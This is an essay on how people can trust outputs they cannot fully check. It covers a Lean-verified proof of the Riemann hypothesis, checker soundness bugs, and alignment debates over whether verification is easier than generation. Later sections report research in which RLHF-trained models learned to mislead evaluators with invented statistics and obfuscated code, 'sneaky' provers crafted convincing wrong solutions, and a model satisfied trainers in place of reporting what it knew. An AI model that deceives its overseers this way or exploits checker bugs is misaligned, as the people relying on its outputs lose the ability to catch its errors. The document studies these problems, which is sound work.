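A checker approves line 3 by comparing symbols to confirm that line 1 consists of line 2, the word "implies" and line 3. The check doesn't depend on what "even" means. A person could approve a million steps this way without learning anything about the subject.

Mathematicians don't write like this, because even a short proof would become enormous. A proof assistant makes it practical by having a computer handle the steps. Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, uses a different logical system from Hilbert's. In Lean every object has a type, a theorem's statement is itself a type, and a proof is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type its author claims. A relatively small part of the software, called the kernel, does this. The tools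 that help people write proofs, and AI systems that write them, don't need to be reliable, because the kernel checks every proof before it is accepted.

Compared with the two-colour checker, a Lean kernel is a complicated program. It is still tiny next to some of the proofs it checks.

### A proof without a paper

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … for suitable values of s and encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2. If true, the conjecture gives the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

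On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It came without a paper. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a four-page note that sketched the mathematics in fragments and an archive of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines of Lean. The archive contained around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, with almost no comments. A prose version drafted with Claude had run past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to publish it. Alpöge also acknowledged not yet having mastered large parts of the argument.

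According to the note, the argument derives from Stepanov's method, which settled a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method relies on polynomials that have the same zero many times over, as (x − 1)⁵ does at 1. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this repetition with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum of length X over primes, the chain has about √X links.

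Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the archive. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of them from established mathematics that Lean's main library lacked. Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by deleting code that the final theorems did not use, but they could remove only about 8 per cent, and the trimmed version never compiled.

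On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems, in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Explaining the proof in ordinary mathematical prose has gone more slowly. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions stated in classical language, but does not prove any of them outright.

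### Four questions about a Lean proof

Eight days before the release, the Xena Project, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which sets out four questions that people should ask about a Lean proof, especially one generated by AI. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four for Alpöge's proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) and expressed "full confidence" in the proof.

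1. Is the formal statement the right one? Alpöge had used the definition of the Riemann hypothesis that was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Experts in Lean and number theory had examined that definition carefully.

2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled the archive and got the same exported proof. In Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the log for all 175,187 modules shows no errors.

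3. Does the code prove that statement? In an archive of this size, a familiar name could have a new and weaker meaning, or the proof could depend on an extra assumption. The community wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

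4. Do independent checkers accept the proof? Lean's own kernel went through every module and rejected nothing. Nanoda, a checker that a different programmer wrote in another language, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Con-leche, a newer checker, took just over three minutes on 64 threads and accepted 1,468,418 declarations (definitions, theorems and the like).

The checkers in the last step worked on an exported copy of the proof, about 62 gigabytes of plain data. This matters because compiling Lean code can run other programs, which might tamper with the result or the computer. The Lean reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommends a tool called Comparator for both. Comparator builds the proof in a sealed-off environment, exports it, and then compares the statement and runs the kernel.

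A full Comparator run on the original proof takes many hours. Rubinstein completed a full run on the compact edition on 26 November, without the sealed environment because the university's computers did not allow it. After five hours, all six kernels had accepted the proof. Sutherland got the same result with the sealed environment.

### What people still have to read

Only the first of Xena's questions required anybody to read mathematics. Put into words, Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is:

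for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, and s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so −2(n + 1) covers −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition s ≠ 1 is needed to match the usual statement because the zeta function is undefined at 1, while functions in Lean have a value everywhere. A number theorist can check this in a few minutes.

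The definitions underlying the statement take longer to check. When Sutherland exported the Riemann hypothesis and the four related statements that Alpöge proved, the file had 51,692 declarations, about 3.5 per cent of the number in the proof. Many of these are small proofs that a checker can verify. There was also some indirect evidence that the statement was right. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formal proof to derive Robin's inequality, a claim about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. An accidentally weakened hypothesis probably would not have led to that result.

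A checker can only confirm that a proof matches its specification, so people still need to understand the specification, even though they no longer need to understand the proof.

Xena's simplest example is a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

This statement is false, even though it looks right and compiles. Natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would eventually notice the mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. If someone had excluded zero but typed n = 3 in place of n ≥ 3, the statement would be a true one that mathematicians have known how to prove for centuries, and every checker would accept the proof.

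Some statements are much longer. Mathlib does not yet have all the concepts needed for the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, so one attempt to state it in Lean takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. Xena also discusses a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called sporadic groups. The file that states the theorem depends on over 250,000 lines of an AI-generated library, of which about 5,600 contain the crucial definitions. Xena reports not having met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

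In Xena's view, the best evidence that the classification statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A proof does rule out a faulty definition that leaves a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false. But it doesn't rule out one that lets in far too many groups, because the theorem would still be true and would be easier to prove.

A Lean proof may also be correct but prove something other than the result in the accompanying paper. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of the 290 does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered every paper's main theorem, but readers who saw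 Lean code attached to a paper could easily have assumed that it did.

Even when a written proof and its Lean version state the same theorem, their arguments may differ. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) examines OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up, and finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. An AI system can change the argument to produce code that Lean accepts, so a successful check does not guarantee that the written proof is free of errors.

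They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no algorithm can solve. The result is about all possible texts, so a number theorist can still check one line about the zeta function, but it is a good reason not to expect a program that can confirm every specification automatically. Alpöge's proof avoided the problem of mismatched arguments because there was no written proof for it to match.

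### Mistakes in the checker

Anyone who relies on a checker must also consider whether it works. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean and a second checker, nanoda, both accepted the disproof, but it was wrong.

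The cause was a soundness bug, meaning a bug that lets a checker accept a false statement. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains it in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When Lean's kernel processed certain complicated type definitions, it dropped any parameter that the definition didn't use, without checking that the parameter made sense. Nanoda did perform that check, but the week-old version that had passed the disproof had an unrelated bug. The false proof contained an expression that the Lean kernel never inspected and that the old nanoda let through. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

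Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, concluded from the bug that independent checking is overrated. Paulson, a long-time developer of the rival proof assistant Isabelle, knew of no case in which a second checker had caught an error that the first one missed, and compared using one to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Paulson's remedy is a smaller kernel. Isabelle derives features such as recursive functions from a few basic axioms. This is laborious, but a mistake in that work can't make the kernel accept a contradiction. Lean builds more of this machinery into the kernel, which is where the bug was.

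Two days later, however, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used AI to look for more mistakes in the Lean kernel and found several, all of which nanoda caught. So a second checker is worth having, although this doesn't affect Paulson's case for a smaller kernel.

The protection a second checker gives depends on where the bad proofs come from. If two checkers each accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their failures were unrelated, both would accept about one in a million. But this calculation applies only to accidental errors. Someone who wants a false proof accepted can look for one that exploits a bug in each checker, and an AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted might do the same. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had seen no AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless explicitly asked to, but AI had become very good at finding them. The release notes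 for Lean (2026) list three more soundness problems, found by AI testing and fixed by mid-September.

Breitner's answer was con-leche, a checker with a mathematical proof that it works. Claude wrote the proof under Breitner's close supervision. It shows that anything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a collection of sets for which all the accepted statements are true. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept one if set theory is consistent. This rules out both the kind of programming mistake behind the Collatz disproof and flaws in Lean's underlying logic.

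Some trust is still necessary. Lean's ordinary kernel checked the proof about con-leche, so a bug in that kernel could have let a faulty proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Breitner addressed this second risk by using AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proving that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. A compiler error would now have to affect both versions in the same way to go unnoticed.

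The Riemann proof was an early test for these tools. The released versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict on it because it used a kind of type they did not support, but a newer version of con-leche then accepted the whole proof. Alpöge's theorem could still be false, but only if a flawed proof got past several checkers with different designs, at least one of which has a proof of its own correctness. That is much less likely than an error in a long proof that only human referees have read.

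### An appeal to authority

A different objection would apply even to a perfect checker. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman accepts that results verified in Lean are true, but argues that believing them on that basis is essentially an appeal to authority. Friedman describes mathematics as methodical doubt, in which people accept a claim only after trying to break it and failing. Someone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon becomes convinced that it can't happen. Lean automates the doubting, but the person who reads its result hasn't tried to break the claim themselves.

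Friedman is right about most people's position. Hardly anyone can judge whether a Lean kernel is sound, and few people had the equipment to run one on the Riemann proof when it came out. Xena reports running out of memory two months earlier while compiling Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and finishing only after Anthropic provided access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. It is awkward for an independent check to rely on the company whose proof is being checked.

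But this authority differs from an expert's word that a proof is correct, because other people can repeat the test. Sutherland published the exported Riemann proof with instructions, and con-leche can check it in under four minutes on a machine with 64 threads and about 50 gigabytes of memory. Doubters can also write their own checker, and a public collection now has 36. Shortening the proof also made the test easier to repeat. According to Jay, the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server, while an ordinary 12-core machine can build the compact edition in one or two hours if Mathlib is already in place.

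The objection therefore gives little reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true. It better supports the claim that people who have seen only the verdict don't know why the hypothesis is true. Whether that matters is a separate question from whether the proof is correct.

### What a field needs

This approach can work in another field only if people there can write and read a specification. The specification for two-colouring fits in a sentence. The one for the classification of finite simple groups takes 5,600 lines of definitions, which makes it hard to read in practice. For many everyday tasks, such as summarising a report or giving advice, nobody has written a specification that would let a program recognise a good result.

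The field also needs a checker that people have good reason to trust, either because it is small enough to examine or because it has been proved correct. The checker must also handle very large inputs. De Moura mentions one Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and warns that the current way of running external checkers won't scale that far.

Finally, someone has to produce the certificate, which may be much harder than producing the answer. The 512-point cap set that FunSearch found is its own certificate for the claim that no three of its points form a line, but not for the claim that no larger cap set exists. According to Mehlhorn, Monte Carlo algorithms, which use random choices and accept a small chance of a wrong answer, can't supply certificates at all.

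For decades, most mathematical research stayed out of proof assistants because certificates took so much work to produce. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's system produced its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Another project, launched in September, aims to formalize all known mathematics, and its founder speaks of the next trillion lines. Checkers may eventually handle a library of that size, but people will still have to read the definitions that its theorems depend on.

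## Judging outputs that no procedure can check

A plan, a piece of policy advice or a long argument rarely comes with a specification, so somebody has to read it and decide. Suppose an AI system gives a town's water company this plan:

1. Stop disinfecting the water with chlorine.
2. Use chloramine instead, which produces fewer harmful by-products.
3. Test the water every day as it leaves the treatment works.

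The plan would do well on a comprehension test, because anyone can follow it and a manager who had read it once could apply it correctly in another town. But if the town has lead pipes, chlorine may be helping to maintain a mineral coating that keeps lead out of the water, and switching to chloramine can break that coating down. A manager who doesn't know this can't foresee that the plan may poison people. The manager may also miss the mistake in step 3, which is that the daily tests won't detect lead that enters the water in the pipes, after it has left the treatment works. Washington, D.C., had high lead levels in its tap water after it switched to chloramine in 2000.

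A reader may be able to follow an output without being able to foresee its consequences or detect its errors. Likewise, someone who has used an air conditioner can foresee that it will cool a room without being able to follow its design, and a bookkeeper can spot a wrong total in a budget without knowing what the budget will do to the economy. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) similarly separates three outcomes for predictive models: whether people can work out what a model will predict, how far they depart from its predictions, and whether they notice its mistakes.

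### Plans that people could not have made

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people could not judge the plans of an AI system much more capable than themselves, even if they read every line. The argument has five premises:

- The system searches among options that people would not think of, so nobody can go through all the possibilities it examined.
- Its plans take effect in the real world, which is too large and too poorly understood for anyone to trace a plan's results by reading it.
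- A plan that people could not have made themselves relies on facts that they don't know.
- Seeing the plan does not supply those facts. People in the thirteenth century could have studied the correct design for an air conditioner and still not understood why the air comes out cold, because they didn't know the physics.
- A system that understands its own situation can choose outputs that deceive the people inspecting them.

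Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with actions large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He concludes that if a plan for such an action would be unsafe to use unchecked, people could not make it safe to use by checking it.

The third premise isn't enough to show that people can't check outputs in general. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the 512-point cap set both contained something that people had failed to find, yet people could check them. The argument works only for an output that has no specification and is good only if its consequences are good. Yudkowsky also sets a high standard by asking whether people can fully understand all of a plan's effects. Nobody can do that, even for their own plans. In practice, people try to rule out unacceptable effects, which is easier but may still be too hard.

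The argument matters more when a mistake would do more harm. A baker may be unable to tell from a recipe with an unfamiliar method whether the bread will be good, but can bake a loaf and taste it, and a bad loaf does little harm. The water plan is a harder case, because people may drink contaminated water for months before anyone tests a tap. Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to this difference and thinks people could eventually solve the problem with unlimited attempts.

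The water company could try the switch on one street first. That would help only if somebody thought to test the taps there. A trial is also weaker evidence if the system may be trying to deceive people, because the harmful part of a plan could take effect after the trial ends.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), thinks Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In Christiano's experience, checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every area of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Confirming that general relativity explains the observations takes physicists far less effort than it took to invent the theory.

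However, many of Christiano's examples involve more than reading. A new computer chip is clearly easier to check than to build if people can run experiments on it. Software is easier to check if people can use it, get clear explanations from its makers and see good tests. For work that is hard to test, such as philosophy papers, Christiano concedes there is less objective evidence but still finds the claim obviously true. The examples therefore give good support for judging the bread but less for judging the water plan on paper.

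Wentworth (2022) argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking seems easier than solving because of a biased sample. Computer scientists often think about problems in NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check. Within NP, checking is generally thought to be easier than solving, but NP excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check. Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that does nothing, but no procedure can tell for every program whether it stops.

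Christiano replied in the comments that people don't have to accept a difficult case. For example, someone who asks for a program that halts can reject one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, and ask for another. Wentworth answered that this works less well against an adversary, who would look for a case that seemed clear to the person checking it but wasn't. The person has to consider every way the output could go wrong, because the adversary needs only one that they will miss.

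They then argued over everyday examples. Wentworth maintained that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either. A meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough to make delegation work, even though some fraud will get through. It is extremely hard to tell whether a program has a security flaw, but it is usually easy to confirm one that somebody has pointed out.

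Christiano's last point applies to the water plan. Few managers would find the flaw unaided, but almost any would see it once a chemist explained that the lead comes from the pipes. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, relies on the same principle in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. If a language model identifies a faulty line of code and an input that makes it fail, a programmer can confirm the bug much more easily than they could have found it.

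But another commenter objected that confirming one flaw doesn't show that there are no others. Suppose a critic finds each serious flaw in a plan with probability 0.9, independently of the others. If the plan has 20 serious flaws, the chance of finding them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. Repeated rounds of criticism would improve those odds, unless some flaws are of a kind that the critic never finds.

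Christiano asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to confirm even after someone has pointed them out. Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such cases, so not having seen any is only very weak evidence that they are rare. Christiano answered that researchers could still test the disagreement by looking for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to notice. Software is a good place to look, because anyone who claims to have found a security hole can prove it by breaking in. Christiano had looked at some results from a contest for writing malicious programs that appear innocent, and thought that laypeople could recognise the trick quickly once shown where it was.

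*Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, supports Christiano's side with a formal result. It makes precise the common belief that finding true statements about a program is harder than checking them. But the result applies where somebody has already written down the statement to check, and the manager of the water company doesn't know that "the taps will be free of lead" is a statement worth checking.

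Wentworth later made a similar objection in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), claiming that most of the goods in an ordinary house are bad in ways that buyers don't notice. For example, a chair and screen may hold someone's neck at an awkward angle, but the pain starts only after hours of use, when its cause is no longer obvious. Buyers don't know what to look for, so manufacturers have little reason to fix the problem. On this view, people who delegate a task to AI will get work that does well on whatever they know how to check. Wentworth adds that a single property people can't verify can make delegation unsafe if their survival depends on it.

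Several readers replied that Wentworth had changed the subject. It is still easier to notice that a chair hurts than to make a better one. Checking can be easier than producing and still require more time or knowledge than people have. If checking always took a tenth of the effort of producing, a plan that took 10,000 hours to devise would still take 1,000 hours to check, and a committee with only an afternoon could not do it. Christiano can therefore be right that checking is easier than producing while Wentworth is right that the committee will approve bad plans.

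The two views lead to the same advice about the bread, which is to taste it. They differ over whether a town would get the right expert to look at the water plan. A chemist could probably review the plan in much less time than it took to develop, but the town would first have to know it needed one. AI critics could help by raising questions that nobody in the town had thought to ask.

### Answers that nobody can check

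Christiano thinks people can't check some of the facts that matter, and he calls these facts inaccessible. Suppose a model learns to predict what Alice will say next, and may represent her thoughts to do so. People can check its predictions against what she says, but if they ask it what she is thinking, they can't check the answer. They also can't check its answers about how much money is really in an account, as opposed to what the statement shows, or about whether an argument is correct, as opposed to convincing.

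The people training the model could reward it for plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts. Christiano worries that two very different models would get the same reward. One reports what it has inferred about Alice. The other predicts which answer will best satisfy its trainers and gives that answer, which will be true when the trainers can check it and otherwise will be whatever they will believe. The second model may even be simpler to learn, since it needs no extra machinery for putting its knowledge of Alice's mind into words.

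Adding more checks doesn't obviously solve the problem, because a capable model can take each new check into account. Christiano saw no clear way forward, but he did see several possible approaches. One was to have an earlier version of a model help check its successor. Another was to learn enough about a model's internal workings to tell whether it was reporting what it knew or merely satisfying its trainers.

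Whether bread tastes good is accessible in Christiano's sense, because the baker can taste it. For the water plan, the results of tomorrow's test at the treatment works are accessible, but the health of the town's children in twenty years is not, at least not in time to train a system on it. A system rewarded for clean test results could learn to write plans that produce them, and step 3 of the plan would be a good way to get such results.

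### Models trained on human approval

Developers commonly train language models on people's judgments through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to get high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to judge the answers.

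The researchers used two tasks for which they knew the right answers but the evaluators did not. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

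For reading, the researchers trained one model on ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They meant this to imitate the evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests. The test results agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

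In all three cases, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models barely became more accurate. The table shows how often the evaluators' verdicts were wrong, and how often they accepted the model's answer on questions it got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Training | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
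| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the first kind of training, the evaluators chose the wrong one of two possible verdicts more than half the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The evaluators put in as much effort after the training as before it, using the full three minutes for reading both times and spending slightly longer on the later programs. The models had become better at defending wrong answers, with invented statistics, selective quotation and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs had become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on their own tests. In one case, a program from the trained model passed every test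 the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58.3 per cent of the benchmark's.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less, so the flawed reward was probably what made the other models misleading, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

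The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and are now well out of date. The time limits were tight, and evaluators had no help from other people or AI tools. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often today's systems mislead experts. But the researchers did not set out to train a deceptive model, and two of the three rewards came from ordinary human ratings, so the result is hard to dismiss as an artefact of an unusual method.

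### Training for solutions that are easy to check

An alternative is to train a model to write solutions whose mistakes a weaker reader can catch. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for getting the right final answer, and its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even though the answers were still right. People had 45 seconds to judge each solution, and according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), they made nearly twice as many errors on these as on less optimised ones.

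The researchers then set up a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. In the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the "helpful" role it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In the "sneaky" role it tries to write incorrect ones that the verifier accepts.

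The sneaky solutions from one round become training examples for the next verifier, so old tricks stop working. In theory, the aim is a helpful prover and a verifier that together satisfy completeness and soundness. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are correct and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that a prover of the same kind can write.

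The reward depends on v, the verifier's score for a solution, and q, which is 1 if the solution suits the prover's role and 0 if it doesn't. The theory requires that

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for all v₁ and v₂, and r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂.

For the helpful prover, a correct solution always ranks above an incorrect one, even a more convincing one, and correct solutions rank by how convincing they are. The version that worked best in practice broke this rule by giving every solution with a below-average score the same penalty, whether or not it was correct.

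In one problem, Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, who is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3, so the father is 45. In the first round, the sneaky prover correctly worked out that Shawna is 9 but then wrote that five times 9 is 36. By the third round, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, which made Shawna 15, and then correctly calculated that her father would be 75. The later mistake is harder to catch because the arithmetic is right, so the reader has to go back to the question to find it.

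Over successive rounds, people became more accurate and faster at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written solutions but was much less accurate. People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions, although that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws. No human took part in the training, so it is encouraging that training against a small model helped people at all.

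Kirchner and colleagues also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. The verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people's verdicts did not improve significantly, again in a flawed pilot. Training became unstable when the verifier was very small. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to judge.

OpenAI reports that the helpful prover achieved half the accuracy improvement of the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax and suspect they overestimated it, because the prover had to solve the problem and explain the solution in the same text.

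Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, test that suspicion. They put the original loss of accuracy at 20 percentage points, with the checkable model at about 60 per cent and the other at 80 per cent. In their own version, a solver learns to get the right answer, and a separate translator then rewrites its solution for a verifier to check. The solver got 57.0 per cent of test problems right and the translator 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for a model trained to do both jobs at once. They used small, old models (Llama 2 and Qwen2), and acknowledge that the joint model may have done badly partly because it had no space to reason before writing its proof.

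So the tax may largely be avoidable, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people could judge the translated solutions. They noted only that the solutions became shorter and more structured. They call a translation faithful if it ends with the solver's answer, as 99.8 per cent did. This is a weaker standard than requiring it to state what determined the answer. A translator could produce a tidy argument unrelated to how the solver reached the answer, like the unfaithful rationales in the car-buying models. When the solver is wrong, the translator is still meant to make its answer convincing, and the method depends on the verifier to reject it.

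### What approval measures

Training on approval changes what approval is worth. Suppose a share π of a system's outputs are good, and readers approve a share a of the good ones and b of the bad ones. The chance that an approved output is good is

πa / (πa + (1 − π)b).

If π is 0.6, a is 0.8 and b is 0.3, readers approve 60 per cent of outputs, and 80 per cent of those they approve are good. If training then raises a to 0.9 and b to 0.65 without improving the outputs, readers approve 80 per cent, but only about 68 per cent of those are good. Someone who watched the approval rate would think the system had improved, although its approved outputs had become less reliable.

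The same thing can happen if developers reward a system for seeming comprehensible, because readers' ratings then partly measure how well the system makes them feel that they have understood. Yudkowsky similarly argues, and Christiano largely agrees, that training a system against a detector of bad intentions partly removes those intentions and partly makes them harder to detect.

Replacing the ratings with a comprehension test would not be enough. The test is harder to pass by flattery, because readers have to apply what they have read, but they can apply a false rule as accurately as a true one. The manager who correctly introduced chloramine in a second town would score full marks.

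A better way to score a system is by how often readers correctly tell good outputs from bad when shown a mixture. If half the outputs are bad, a reader who approves everything is right only 50 per cent of the time, so making every output look convincing doesn't improve the system's score. Kirchner and colleagues measured human accuracy in roughly this way, though they trained only against the small verifier.

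To check whether the test works, somebody must know which outputs are bad. A new water plan has no answer key, unlike a school mathematics problem. Developers could use old plans whose results are known, or plant mistakes in good ones, but they would then be assuming that readers and systems behave the same way when the mistakes are new. That assumption may not hold. Wen and colleagues tried a method that uses a model's internal activity to detect faulty programs. It had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write such programs, but it did little better than chance on their own model, whose outputs had become misleading through RLHF.

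Readers can also get help from a model that criticizes the output. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw criticisms written by a model. With a critic, part of the reader's task becomes confirming flaws, which is easier than finding them. But a critic can also be persuasive and wrong, so its developers should reward it for criticisms that turn out to be right, not for ones that readers accept. A critic's failure to find flaws is informative only if people know how often it misses the kinds that matter.

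Even with good critics, some outputs will be too hard for any reader to understand. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that nobody can follow. People can build the accelerator and see what happens, or they can reject designs they don't understand and lose whatever benefits those designs might have offered.

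## Must a system be understood before it is relied on?

Building an accelerator that nobody understands, to see whether it works, means relying on tests alone. In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint argues that testing is not enough for anything so complicated. Flint uses "search" for what an optimising process does and "design" for ordinary human engineering. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People are justified in trusting an artefact only if they have tested it thoroughly or understand how it works.
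2. Testing alone is enough only for simple artefacts.
3. People understand a complex artefact by dividing it into parts that each have a simple and accurate description.
4. Design produces artefacts with such parts, and search does not.
5. People therefore can't justifiably trust a complex artefact that search has produced.

The conclusion would rule out relying on almost any large AI system, although, as Flint says, people can make a lot of money by deploying them anyway.

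### Design as construction and factorisation

Flint describes design as a loop between construction, in which people put materials together until they have something that works, and factorisation, in which they rearrange it into parts that they can describe briefly. Someone building a shed needs to know that a length of timber is strong and can be cut but not bent, and can ignore how the sawmill produced it. Similarly, a programmer using a database thinks about rows and tables and ignores where the bits are in memory.

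Flint calls such a description a "helpful story". It has to be simple, and accurate in the sense that people who treat the artefact as that simple are not harmed or surprised. Engineers who construct without factorising end up with something like a house where electricians keep adding cables and never remove any, while those who factorise too early divide up a problem they don't yet understand.

In Flint's sense, an artefact is comprehensible if it has a helpful story and consists of parts that are also comprehensible, with only a limited amount of "glue" between them. A car qualifies because a driver can use it without knowing about the engine, and a mechanic can open the engine and find parts with descriptions of their own. A network that tells cats from dogs has a story for its users (a picture goes in and a label comes out), but nobody can take the network apart and check that story piece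 by piece. Aircraft regulators expect to be able to check a design this way. According to Flint, when the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a new aircraft, it relies on both tests and the manufacturer's description of each subsystem and how it works.

Search builds programs and evaluates them, but has no step that divides them into separate parts. Most possible programs are tangled, so a search that scores programs only on their results will nearly always return a tangled one. Even if training began with a neatly divided network, almost any adjustment would make it less neat.

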